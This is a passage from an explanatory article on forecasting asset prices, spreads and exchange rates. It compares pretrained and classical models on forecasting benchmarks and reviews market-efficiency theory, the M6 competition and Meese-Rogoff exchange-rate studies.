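| Nature | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 88% |

A pretrained model came first in five of the seven fields, and neural networks trained on each dataset came first in sales and in web and cloud services. The classical methods were closest to the leader in economics and finance, and ARIMA had the lowest percentage error of any model on monthly data. Aksu and colleagues acknowledge that several of the pretrained models had seen some of the test data during training, which may explain part of their lead.

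The label "economics and finance" is misleading for anyone interested in asset prices. The group has 99,974 series, and the number at each frequency matches M4 except for 26 missing yearly series. It is therefore the M4 dataset without those 26 series, and it includes M4's population and industry data. Compared with the seasonal naive forecast, ARIMA's percentage error in this group was 6 percent lower and the no-change forecast's was 22 percent higher. On a collection of share prices, ARIMA and the no-change forecast would have almost the same error.

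The classical methods fall further behind in a newer benchmark, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), which compared 21 methods on 100 forecasting tasks. The table gives the average reduction in MASE relative to a seasonal naive forecast.

| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained, Amazon) | 35.5% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained, Google) | 30.2% |
| Ensemble of classical methods | 16.4% |
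| ARIMA | 11.6% |
| Theta | 11.0% |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.3% |
| No change | −16.7% |
| Drift | −18.1% |

The set-up put the classical methods at some disadvantage. To save time, the researchers gave them only the last 1,000 observations and let them model seasonal cycles of at most 200 steps. A day of five-minute data has 288 steps, so the methods could not model its daily cycle. Chronos-2 could also use outside information such as weather or promotions, which improved its forecasts on the tasks that included it.

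Data frequency also affects the results. The benchmark has many more hourly and daily tasks than monthly, quarterly or yearly ones. When Shchur and colleagues weighted six frequency groups equally, the classical ensemble's win rate against other methods rose from 45.5 to 52.7 percent. Its average improvement in probability forecasts rose from 20.7 to 23.2 percent, while Chronos-2's fell from 47.3 to 44.1 percent. The order of the leading models hardly changed.

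Newer pretrained models have since taken the lead on fev-bench. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) listed TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 as the top five of 29 methods. TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tabular data that had no special training on time series, came sixth. These results are not evidence about share prices or exchange rates, because no task in fev-bench consists of daily asset prices. Its economic tasks cover subjects such as consumption, employment, tourism and life expectancy.

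### Returns and spreads in the same test

Until recently it was hard to tell whether a forecast had failed because of the method or the series, since most researchers prepared their own data. Jeremiah Bejarano of the US Office of Financial Research and six coauthors addressed this problem in *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*. They cleaned 25 financial datasets according to the standard procedure for each market and ran about a dozen methods on all of them. Each method forecast a series using only that series' past values.

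Twelve of the datasets contain returns on assets such as shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Five contain basis spreads, which are gaps between two prices or interest rates that would be nearly equal if trading between them were free and riskless. One example is the gap between the price of a US Treasury bond and the price implied by its futures contract. The other eight include Treasury yields and measures of banks' cash and leverage.

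The results below come from the Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark. R² is measured relative to each series' historical mean.

| Series | Method family | Median MASE | Median R² | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Historical mean | 0.746 | 0 | 0 |
| | Classical | 0.832 | −0.038 | −0.079 |
| | Hybrid | 0.812 | −0.025 | −0.347 |
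| | Deep learning | 0.726 | −0.029 | −0.258 |
| Basis spreads | Historical mean | 1.784 | 0 | 0 |
| | Classical | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.428 |
| | Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.621 | 0.552 |
| | Deep learning | 0.492 | 0.624 | 0.541 |
| Other | Historical mean | 1.823 | 0 | 0 |
| | Classical | 0.818 | 0.030 | 0.264 |
| | Hybrid | 0.786 | 0.097 | 0.318 |
| | Deep learning | 0.805 | 0.044 | 0.124 |

On returns, every family of methods had a typical squared error 2.5 to 3.8 percent larger than that of the historical mean forecast. The classical methods had the worst median R² but by far the best average R². The hybrid and deep learning averages were much lower than their medians, so these methods must have failed badly on some of the datasets.

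The MASE figures for returns make the methods look more accurate than they are. A score of 0.73 means that a method's error was 27 percent smaller than the average absolute change from one return to the next, which is a weak benchmark. If returns are independent with variance σ², the difference between two of them has variance 2σ² and is typically √2 times as large as a return's distance from its mean. For normally distributed returns, a forecaster who knows only the true mean will therefore have a MASE of about 1/√2, or 0.71. Deep learning had a slightly lower median MASE than the historical mean, possibly because its forecasts were closer to the median return, which minimizes expected absolute error.

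Deep learning gave useful improvements over the classical methods on basis spreads, but it did not double their accuracy. It raised the median R² from 0.569 to 0.624 and reduced the median MASE by 29 percent but the average MASE by only 10 percent. The Office of Financial Research reported that the newer methods doubled predictive accuracy, which is true only in comparison with the historical mean. An R² of 0.624 means that deep learning left 38 percent of the historical mean's squared error. The classical methods left 43 percent, so they also more than halved it.

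The blog post also says deep learning has the highest median accuracy on the bank and intermediary indicators, but in the figures for that group, the hybrids lead on both median measures.

### Exchange rates and macroeconomic price indices

Beck, Dovern and Vogl made a similar comparison in *Mind the naive forecast!*, using a no-change forecast as the benchmark. Besides ARIMA and exponential smoothing, they tested a Bayesian model that forecasts several series jointly, a tree-based method and four kinds of neural network. Many of these methods beat the benchmark on macroeconomic price indices, but none did so consistently on exchange rates and stock prices.

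The machine-learning models also lost more accuracy than the statistical ones on moving to the highly volatile series. The mean R² figures for returns in the Office of Financial Research benchmark are consistent with this. A flexible model can fit noise in more ways, and the resulting errors reduce accuracy more when there is little signal to find.

The two studies used different benchmarks, which give nearly the same forecast for a share or currency over a day. But for a spread, the historical mean is often easy to beat, because a spread that is wide today will probably still be wide tomorrow.

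### Persistence

A simple model shows how much persistence alone can explain. Take a series that fluctuates around a fixed mean with variance V, and let ρ be the correlation between its value today and its value on the date being forecast. The mean squared errors of three forecasts are

Historical mean: V

Latest value: 2(1 − ρ)V

Mean plus ρ times today's distance from it: (1 − ρ²)V

The third forecast is the best one that uses only today's value in a linear formula. The table converts the errors into R².

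| ρ | Latest value against the mean | Best formula against the mean | Best formula against the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

At ρ = 0.8, repeating the latest value gives an R² of 0.60 against the historical mean, about what the classical and deep learning methods achieved on basis spreads. The published comparison has no row for the no-change forecast, so readers cannot tell how much the methods improved on it. Some of their improvement over the historical mean may come just from starting with the latest spread.

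The row for ρ = 0 describes returns that are unrelated from one day to the next. Repeating yesterday's return then has twice the squared error of forecasting the mean. Repeating yesterday's return is also different from forecasting no change in the price, and a study that calls both forecasts "naive" can make a model look good by comparing it with the repeated return.

*FinStressTS* (2026), a benchmark of artificial financial series, includes a close match. In its baseline scenario, the naive forecast had an error of 1.127, about √2 times the 0.797 error of a one-lag autoregression, a model of the third kind above. The neural networks did not improve on the autoregression. Across eight scenarios with different amounts of persistence and noise, the autoregression had the lowest error in six and was within half a percent of the lowest in the other two. The artificial data may favour a simple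 model, but the results show that a simple model can be enough to beat a poor benchmark by a large margin.

A series can have a persistent level and still be hard to forecast. Castle and colleagues regressed each M4 series on its own previous value and found coefficients close to 1 at every frequency, much as one would for share prices. Unlike share prices, however, many economic series also change in predictable ways.

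Suppose that a consumer price index rises by 0.25 percent a month on average and that its monthly changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 percent. A forecast that includes the average rise will have a mean squared error 61 percent lower than the no-change forecast. On Nau's monthly data for the S&P 500, the reduction was less than 2 percent. Inflation also tends to stay high or low for many months, so an ARIMA model can improve on the average rise by using recent changes, which are much less informative for the S&P 500.

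### Seasonality

Regular cycles explain much of the no-change forecast's poor record on general benchmarks. Electricity use at three in the morning is a bad guide to use at six in the evening, and use on the previous evening is a much better one. On fev-bench, the no-change forecast's error was 16.7 percent larger than that of a seasonal naive forecast, although neither uses a fitted model. Classical methods can handle one stable cycle well. Neural networks have more room to improve on them when daily and weekly cycles overlap or depend on the weather.

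Castle and colleagues found no five-day cycle in M4's daily series when they used changes in the logarithm. With levels, the standard test often detected a cycle, the same false alarm that Fiorucci and colleagues warned about.

Basis spreads have a calendar pattern. The Office of Financial Research points to funding pressure around the end of each quarter. Flexible methods can learn this pattern from past quarters, which is a plausible reason for their advantage over the classical methods on spreads, though the published averages do not separate the quarter-end effect from ordinary persistence.

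### Whether anyone can trade on the forecast

When traders can predict a rise in a share price or exchange rate, they have a reason to buy now, and their buying brings the rise forward. This removes the kind of pattern that makes macroeconomic indices easy to forecast. A consumer price index, for example, can rise predictably for years because nobody can buy the services it includes, such as haircuts, rented housing and restaurant meals, and resell them a year later.

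A price pattern can survive if the trade that would remove it is expensive. Storing electricity from night to evening is costly, so its daily price cycle persists. To close a basis spread, traders buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one, which takes borrowed money and space on a bank's balance sheet. The Office of Financial Research notes that spreads tend to widen when funding becomes scarce, which is when fewer traders can afford to close them.

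Neither study isolates the effect of trading. Macroeconomic indices differ from exchange rates in volatility and average growth as well as tradability, and basis spreads are levels, whereas returns are changes. A Treasury yield is also a level, and it is persistent even though investors trade the underlying bonds all day. Returns on those bonds are among the series on which no family of methods beat the historical mean.

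## How trading removes predictable price changes

Bond yields can be persistent despite constant trading because traders compete away only the predictable profit from holding an asset that exceeds the return they need to cover risk and costs. For a share or a currency, that profit is nearly the same as the price change forecasters try to predict.

### How a forecast changes today's price

Suppose a share costs 100, and traders learn this morning that its expected price tomorrow is 105. Anyone who buys at 100 expects to gain 5 percent in a day, so buyers bid more than 100 and owners refuse to sell at 100. At 102 the expected gain is still almost 3 percent, so the bidding continues until the expected gain just compensates for the risk of holding the share overnight and the cost of trading. If traders require 0.03 percent a day for the risk and trading is free, today's price settles at 105/1.0003,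 or 104.97. When traders expect a fall, their selling lowers today's price in the same way.

The share still rises by about 5 percent, but it does so today, when the information arrives. The forecastable change left for tomorrow is 0.03 percent.

Trading costs leave room for somewhat larger predictable changes. If buying and selling a share costs 0.1 percent of its price, predictable daily changes smaller than that are not worth trading on. When daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent, forecasting those changes gives an R² of at most (0.1/1)², or 1 percent, relative to a forecast of zero. The true limit is probably lower, because an investor who was going to buy anyway can choose the better day at no extra cost, and a trader who holds for several weeks pays the cost only once.

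### Samuelson's theorem

The economist Paul Samuelson gave this argument a mathematical form in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015). His example was a futures contract, an agreement to buy a commodity such as wheat on a later date T at a price fixed now. Let S be the ordinary market price of wheat on date T, and let Φₜ be everything traders know on day t. Samuelson assumed that competition sets the futures price F equal to the expected value of S:

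Fₜ = E[S | Φₜ]

Tomorrow's futures price will be E[S | Φₜ₊₁], based on whatever traders know by then. Its expected value today is

E[Fₜ₊₁ | Φₜ] = E[ E[S | Φₜ₊₁] | Φₜ ] = E[S | Φₜ] = Fₜ

If traders expected to raise their estimate tomorrow, they would already have raised it today. This follows from the law of iterated expectations, and it means that today's futures price is the best forecast of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

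For example, suppose wheat will cost 80 after a good harvest and 120 after a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Today's futures price is 100. After tomorrow's weather report, the chance of a bad harvest will be either 75 or 25 percent, with equal probability, so the futures price will move to 110 or 90, which average to today's price of 100.

The proof holds however the market price of wheat behaves. Wheat can get cheaper after every harvest and more expensive every spring, and changes in the price of a contract for one fixed date will still be unpredictable, because traders have already allowed for the season. The argument extends to a share if its price equals the expected discounted value of its future dividends. Samuelson also covered the case in which the price grows at a constant average rate, which corresponds to a random walk with drift in log prices.

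### What market efficiency does and does not imply

Researchers had found that share prices resembled random walks before they had a rigorous theory of why. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, brought the evidence and the theory together. He called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information, and pointed out that nobody can test this definition without also specifying what return investors require. Let μₜ be the return that investors require for holding a share from day t to day t + 1, given its risk. In an efficient market the return beyond that amount is a "fair game":

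E[rₜ₊₁ − μₜ | Φₜ] = 0

Then no trading rule based on Φₜ has an expected return above the required return. Fama distinguished three versions according to what Φₜ contains. The weak form covers only past prices, the semi-strong form adds other public information such as company accounts, and the strong form adds private information. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA models use only past prices, so trading on their forecasts can be expected to earn more than the required return only if even the weak form fails.

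The fair-game condition allows average returns to differ from zero. If μₜ is constant and positive, prices drift upward, and the historical-mean forecast estimates that drift.

μₜ can also vary over time. Investors may demand a higher return in a recession, when losses would hurt them more. Prices then fall, which raises expected returns, and a model that detects this can forecast returns even if the market has made no pricing mistake. This makes market efficiency hard to test because, as Fama acknowledged, the result depends partly on whether the researcher has made the right assumption about required returns.

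Volatility can also be predictable. A bet on a fair coin with a stake of 1 today and 10 tomorrow has an expected gain of zero on both days, but everyone knows that tomorrow's gain or loss will be ten times as large. The fair-game condition allows this because it restricts only the average return, while Fama's strict definition of a random walk rules it out because it requires the whole distribution of returns to stay the same.

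Fama concluded that the evidence supported market efficiency with few exceptions, but he called it an extreme hypothesis and did not expect it to be literally true.

### Why some predictability should survive

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) set out a logical problem with perfectly efficient markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Gathering information costs money. If prices already reflected all of it, people would earn nothing by gathering it and would stop, and prices would then no longer reflect it.

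In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, a risky asset pays u = θ + ε. Traders can learn θ at a cost c, but nobody can learn ε. Informed traders buy when θ is high, which raises the price, so other traders can learn something about θ from the price. They can't learn θ exactly because the asset's supply also varies randomly, and a high price may just mean that supply is low. As more traders pay to learn θ, the price reveals more about it and the advantage of paying shrinks. Traders stop paying when the advantage is only just worth c.

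If some traders pay and others don't, their expected benefit must be the same in equilibrium. With a measuring how strongly traders dislike risk, this requires

Var(u | θ) / Var(u | price) = e^(−2ac)

The left side is the mean squared error of an informed forecast divided by that of the best forecast from the price alone. The informed forecast's R² relative to the price-only forecast is therefore 1 − e^(−2ac), which is roughly 2ac when the cost is small. For example, if a is 3 divided by the trader's wealth and the information costs 0.1 percent of that wealth per period, the R² is about 0.6 percent. Better information doesn't raise the R², because informed traders act on it more strongly and the price then reveals more of it.

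In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, some predictability survives and rewards people who pay for information that others lack. They called this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Almost anyone can run an ARIMA model on public closing prices at negligible cost, so the same reasoning suggests that doing so should give almost no advantage.

### Variance ratios and the random walk

Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, tested whether US share prices follow an exact random walk. If successive returns are uncorrelated, the variance of a return over q weeks is q times the variance over one week. The test statistic is

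VR(q) = Var(q-week return) / [q × Var(1-week return)]

The variance ratio VR(q) is the variance of q-period returns divided by q times the variance of one-period returns, and it should be close to 1 for a random walk. For q = 2, the variance of the sum of two returns with correlation ρ is 2σ²(1 + ρ), so VR(2) = 1 + ρ. With weekly returns, a VR(2) above 1 means that a good week tends to be followed by another good week. Lo and MacKinlay designed their test to allow for changing volatility, which could otherwise have led them to reject the random walk even if returns were uncorrelated.

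The data covered 1,216 weeks from September 1962 to December 1985. For an index that weights every share equally, VR(2) was 1.30. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, which is the R² of a forecast based on the previous week's return, measured against the historical mean on the same data.

| Series | Correlation of successive weekly returns | Implied R² |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio of the smallest fifth of firms | 0.42 | 18% |
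| Equal-weighted index | 0.30 | 9% |
| Portfolio of the largest fifth of firms | 0.14 | 2% |
| Average individual share | −0.03 | 0.1% |

Small shares trade less often than large ones, so their recorded prices can react late to news and create a false correlation between an index's successive returns. Lo and MacKinlay estimated that this effect would produce a weekly correlation of only 0.021 if 10 percent of shares failed to trade on a typical day, and 0.17 if half failed to trade. Late prices therefore cannot explain all of the observed weekly correlation of 0.30.

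Individual shares showed no such pattern. Lo and MacKinlay suggested that each return combines a somewhat predictable market-wide component with company-specific noise. The noise cancels in a portfolio of hundreds of shares, but anyone forecasting a single share faces all of it.

The index pattern also did not necessarily offer easy profits. An equal-weighted index gives a tiny company as much weight as a giant one, so a trader would have had to buy and sell many small, thinly traded shares every week. The evidence against a random walk was weaker for an index weighted by company value and came mainly from the first half of the period. With four-week returns, the test generally did not reject the random walk for either index. Lo and MacKinlay warned that rejecting a random walk does not show that a market is inefficient, because the returns investors require can vary.

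In *Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices*, Yilmaz (2004) applied similar tests to moving windows of data up to September 2003. Prices tended to come closer to a random walk as firms became larger and their shares easier to trade, which fits the idea that cheap trading removes predictable price changes.

### What happens after a predictor is published

If traders remove predictable returns once they know about them, a predictor should weaken after researchers publish it. McLean and Pontiff tested this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), using 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. Each predictor is a characteristic, such as a firm's size or recent stock return, that had distinguished shares with high later returns from those with low ones. For each predictor, McLean and Pontiff formed a portfolio that buys the fifth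 of shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

In a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record, returns were 26 percent lower before publication and 58 percent lower after it. The 26 percent is an upper limit on how much of the original return was a statistical accident, because some of that fall may have come from traders who read the research before it appeared in a journal. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publication.

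Other evidence in the study supports that explanation. Trading in the affected shares increased after publication, and short sellers shifted towards the shares with low predicted returns. Returns fell less for predictors concentrated in shares that are risky or expensive to trade. They fell more for predictors that need only price and trading data, which are the easiest to copy. Statistical tests rejected both the hypothesis that the returns had not changed and the hypothesis that they had disappeared completely.

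All these predictors concern which shares will do better than others. Forecasts of the whole market's return are based on far fewer independent observations, and their predictors have a weaker record.

### The M6 competition

In tests on historical data, researchers may have chosen their methods after seeing the data. The M6 competition avoided this by having teams forecast prices in real time. After a trial round in February 2022, it ran 12 scored rounds of four weeks each, ending in February 2023. Teams forecast 50 shares from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds, could use any data they liked, and competed for 300,000 dollars in prizes. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and results.

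In the forecasting task, teams did not predict prices. They gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on. For one asset the score was

RPS = (1/5) Σ (Qⱼ − Fⱼ)²

Here Fⱼ is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in group j or lower, and Qⱼ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The benchmark gave every asset a 20 percent chance of finishing in each group, which always produces an average score of 0.16. Like a no-change forecast, it treats all assets as equally likely to do well.

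In the investment task, teams chose how much of each asset to buy or sell short. The organisers divided each portfolio's total return by the standard deviation of its daily returns. The benchmark, which held equal amounts of all 100 assets, gained 0.5 percent over the year.

| Result among the 163 teams that entered from the start | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the forecasting benchmark | 38 | 23.3% |
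| Beat the investment benchmark | 47 | 28.8% |
| Beat both | 11 | 6.7% |

If success in one task were unrelated to success in the other, about 6.7 percent of the teams (23.3 percent of 28.8 percent) would have beaten both benchmarks, and 6.7 percent did. Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04.

A likely reason is that a team could beat the forecasting benchmark without knowing which assets would rise. Suppose a volatile share has a 30 percent chance of finishing in the top group, a 30 percent chance of finishing in the bottom group, and 15, 10 and 15 percent chances of finishing in the three groups between. The benchmark's expected score on that share is 0.188. A forecaster who knows only how much the share tends to move, and so knows these probabilities, has an expected score of 0.183, which is almost 3 percent better. The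 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecasting benchmark by at most 2.2 percent.

Teams were also too confident. Even among those that beat the forecasting benchmark, events given more than a 30 percent chance happened less often than predicted. Averaging all the teams' forecasts reduced this error, and the average beat the benchmark although most teams did not.

Success rates were low partly because some teams made little effort. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted a new entry in every round, and 39 never updated their first one. All five winners of the forecasting task updated their entries in every round.

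### The entry built on option prices

Peter Cotton entered a worldwide forecasting contest without a forecasting model of his own. He derived his probabilities from the prices of options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. An option is worth more when traders expect the asset to move a lot, so its price contains an estimate of future volatility. *Worldwide Forecasting Contest Supports Efficient Market Hypothethis* (2023), a press release from Cotton's company Microprediction, reported that the entry finished seventh, ahead of 96 percent of participants. Cotton argued that the few teams ahead of him were probably lucky, and that no team had proved it could outperform the options market.

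Cotton had an interest in this conclusion. The press release also promotes a book in which he argues that companies should use small markets to make predictions. An interview published by the software company Lokad introduces him as chief data scientist at Intech, one of the sponsors of M6.

Seventh place among 163 teams is consistent with the claim of beating 96 percent of them, and the result is plausible because the forecasting task strongly rewarded knowledge of volatility. It shows that a public market price already contained most of what the other teams knew about the spread of outcomes. It is weaker evidence that nobody can forecast the direction of returns, because an entry can score well without predicting direction.

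### What one year of data can show

A year of results gives better evidence of skill at forecasting than at investing, because each round scored a team's forecasts for 100 assets but produced only one portfolio return. Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all 12 rounds. If each round had been a coin toss, the expected number of teams doing this would have been 0.04 out of 163, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. No team beat the investment benchmark in every round.

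Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, calculated each team's Sharpe ratio, the annual return divided by its standard deviation. The best was 2.58, which would be outstanding for a professional fund. But over one year, the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio with no expected gain varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1. The highest of 163 such independent portfolios would average about 2.7, and the highest of 50 about 2.2, so luck alone could produce a ratio about as high as the best team's. Schneider and colleagues also found that most teams did not significantly outperform randomly chosen portfolios, and that some random portfolios mixing purchases and short sales did well enough to win.

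The prizes may have made luck more important. A contestant gains a lot by finishing first but faces no extra penalty for finishing last, which encourages risky portfolios. In a simulated version of the contest, *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) found that a team could substantially raise its chance of a top rank by adjusting its portfolio to the current standings.

Makridakis and colleagues therefore say that their data can neither confirm nor reject market efficiency. Identifying investment skill would require a much longer record. A fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 16 years of returns before its average gain reached two standard errors, and markets can change a great deal in that time. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin from 1965 to 2002, but its performance did not differ significantly from the index's between 2003 and 2022.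 Makridakis and colleagues suggest that imitators and the company's growing size both contributed to this change.

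## Why economic fundamentals rarely improve exchange rate forecasts

Economic theory links exchange rates to fundamentals such as money supplies, national incomes, interest rates, inflation and trade balances. Competition between traders should remove most predictable changes, but it leaves some. If dollar deposits pay 2 percent a year more than German mark deposits, investors who ignore risk will hold both only if they expect the dollar to lose about 2 percent against the mark over the year, or 0.17 percent a month. In the late 1970s the typical monthly movement in the dollar-mark rate was 3.2 percent, so adding the expected change to a no-change forecast would have reduced its mean squared error by only about 0.3 percent.

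### Meese and Rogoff's test

Economists in the 1970s built exchange rate models that fitted past data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether three of these models could also forecast. All three are versions of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅B + a₆B\* + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, and asterisks mark foreign variables. The letters m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation, B is the accumulated trade balance and u is an error. The flexible-price monetary model uses only money, income and interest rates. The sticky-price model adds expected inflation because it allows goods prices to adjust slowly. The Hooper-Morton model also adds trade balances.

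The data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's rate against the mark, the yen and the pound, and against a trade-weighted average of currencies. From November 1976 they re-estimated every model each month and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead.

Forecasting next year's exchange rate with this equation requires next year's money supply, income and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff used the actual future values, so errors in predicting the fundamentals could not explain a poor result. The models were still less accurate than the no-change forecast. The table shows typical errors (RMSE), approximately in percent, for a version that uses price levels instead of money and income. The main version gave similar results.

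| Dollar against | Months ahead | No change | Flexible-price | Sticky-price | Hooper-Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted average | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
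| | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The other forecasts Meese and Rogoff tested did no better. These came from six ways of extrapolating each exchange rate from its own past, a joint model of the exchange rate and all the fundamentals, and the forward rate, which is the price agreed today for exchanging currencies later. Adding a constant trend, or drift, to the no-change forecast reduced the error for the pound by about 0.5 percent at six and twelve months, but made the forecasts for the yen and the trade-weighted dollar much worse.

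In a few cases, a model did beat the no-change forecast. The sticky-price model had a twelve-month error of 16.0 percent for the yen against the mark, compared with 19.4 percent for no change. With a different measure of expected inflation, the Hooper-Morton model did slightly better than no change for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months, but that series consisted of monthly averages, which can make a no-change forecast easier to beat. Neither result carried over to most of the other currencies.

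The short test period contained about 55 one-month forecasts, and the twelve-month forecasts overlapped so much that they covered fewer than five separate years. Meese and Rogoff could therefore show that the models were not significantly better than the no-change forecast, but not that the no-change forecast was significantly better than the models.

The models may have failed because a few years of data gave poor estimates of their coefficients. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) instead took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research on money demand and prices. Across a wide range of coefficient values, the models still performed poorly at horizons of up to a year and improved only occasionally at longer horizons. Meese and Rogoff also considered whether the true coefficients had shifted after the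 oil shocks and changes in policy, but they could not identify one main cause of the failure.

### How a true model can fail to forecast

A poor forecasting record doesn't prove that a model is false. Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, showed that a correct model of the exchange rate can produce something very close to a random walk. Their starting point is that today's rate depends partly on today's fundamentals, f, and partly on the rate people expect next quarter:

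sₜ = (1 − b)fₜ + bEₜ[sₜ₊₁]

The discount factor b, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the expected rate. Next quarter's rate depends in the same way on the quarter after it, and repeated substitution gives a present-value formula:

sₜ = (1 − b)(fₜ + bEₜ[fₜ₊₁] + b²Eₜ[fₜ₊₂] + …)

With b = 0.5, the current quarter and the next three have 94 percent of the total weight. With b = 0.98, they have 8 percent, so the exchange rate depends almost entirely on what people expect in later years.

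Suppose that growth in the fundamental tends to persist, with half of each quarter's change carrying over into the next:

Δfₜ = 0.5Δfₜ₋₁ + εₜ

An unexpected rise of 1 percent this quarter then leads to further expected rises of 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, which add up to 2 percent in total. Putting these expectations into the present-value formula gives the change in the exchange rate:

Δsₜ = [0.5(1 − b)/(1 − 0.5b)]Δfₜ₋₁ + εₜ/(1 − 0.5b)

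The first term is predictable from last quarter's data and the second is news. As b approaches 1, the predictable term shrinks to zero while the response to news approaches the full 2 percent. The last column of the table shows roughly how many quarters of data a researcher would need for the estimated relation between Δsₜ and Δfₜ₋₁ to be two standard errors from zero.

| b | Immediate response to 1% news | Change one quarter later | R² against no change | Quarters needed |
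|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33% | 0.33% | 7.7% | 52 |
| 0.9 | 1.82% | 0.09% | 0.33% | 1,200 |
| 0.95 | 1.90% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 4,800 |
| 0.98 | 1.96% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 30,000 |

In this example the fundamental causes every movement in the exchange rate, yet with b = 0.98 it would take 7,500 years of data to detect its forecasting power. A longer horizon does not help, because after the initial jump the rate rises by only another 0.04 percent in total, while unpredictable news keeps accumulating. *Long-Horizon Forecasts of Asset Prices* (Engel, Wang and Wu, 2009) likewise describes current fundamentals in such models as having very weak forecasting power.

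The argument requires fundamentals whose changes are permanent or nearly so, and a discount factor, b, close to 1. Engel and West could not reject the hypothesis that changes are permanent for any of the fundamentals they examined. They put b at 0.97 to 0.98 per quarter, using estimates of how strongly the demand for money responds to interest rates. Estimates of how German and Japanese interest rates responded to exchange rates gave values of 0.988 and 0.978.

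If exchange rates reflect expected fundamentals, exchange rates should help to predict fundamentals. Engel and West tested this with quarterly data from 1974 to 2001 for the dollar against six currencies. Past exchange rate changes helped to predict a fundamental in 9 of 36 tests at the 5 percent significance level, when chance alone would produce about two. Fundamentals significantly helped to predict exchange rates in only one test. Engel and West call the link modest because the 36 tests are not independent and exchange rates did not significantly help to predict any fundamental for Canada or the United Kingdom.

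Their simple case also cannot explain why Meese and Rogoff's models failed even with known future fundamentals. In the example above, a forecaster who knew the next value of f could work out the news and forecast the exchange rate exactly. For the models to fail, traders must be reacting to news about years beyond the forecast date, or something economists do not measure must be moving the rate. Engel and West accept that unmeasured shocks, such as changes in the extra return investors demand for risk, could explain the random walk without a high discount factor. They also estimated the present value of fundamentals from the fundamentals' own past, using b = 0.9. Changes in this estimate had correlations of only −0.21 to 0.19 with actual exchange rate changes.

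Later theorists disagree about how far the result extends. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: A Generalization* (Nason and Rogers, 2008) extends it to a broader class of open-economy models. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Closing a Two-Country Model* argues that, in a model that includes both countries, a discount factor of exactly 1 conflicts with how exchange rates and fundamentals move together.

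### Four decades of published tests

Since 1983 many researchers have reported models that beat the no-change forecast. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 forecast errors from just under 50 studies and divided each by the error of a random walk over the same period. The average ratio was 1.042, so the models' errors were on average about 4 percent larger than the random walk's. The ratios varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

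Jackson and Magkonis then estimated which features of a study were associated with better results. The table shows their main estimates as percentages. A negative number means a smaller error relative to the random walk.

| Feature | Difference in relative error |
|---|---|
| Purchasing power parity instead of a monetary model | −7% |
| Taylor rule instead of a monetary model | about 0 |
| Real interest rates instead of a monetary model | +9% |
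| Nonlinear instead of linear method | +5% |
| Data from several countries combined | −3% |
| Each additional year of forecast horizon | −2% |
| Publication in a top journal | −3% |

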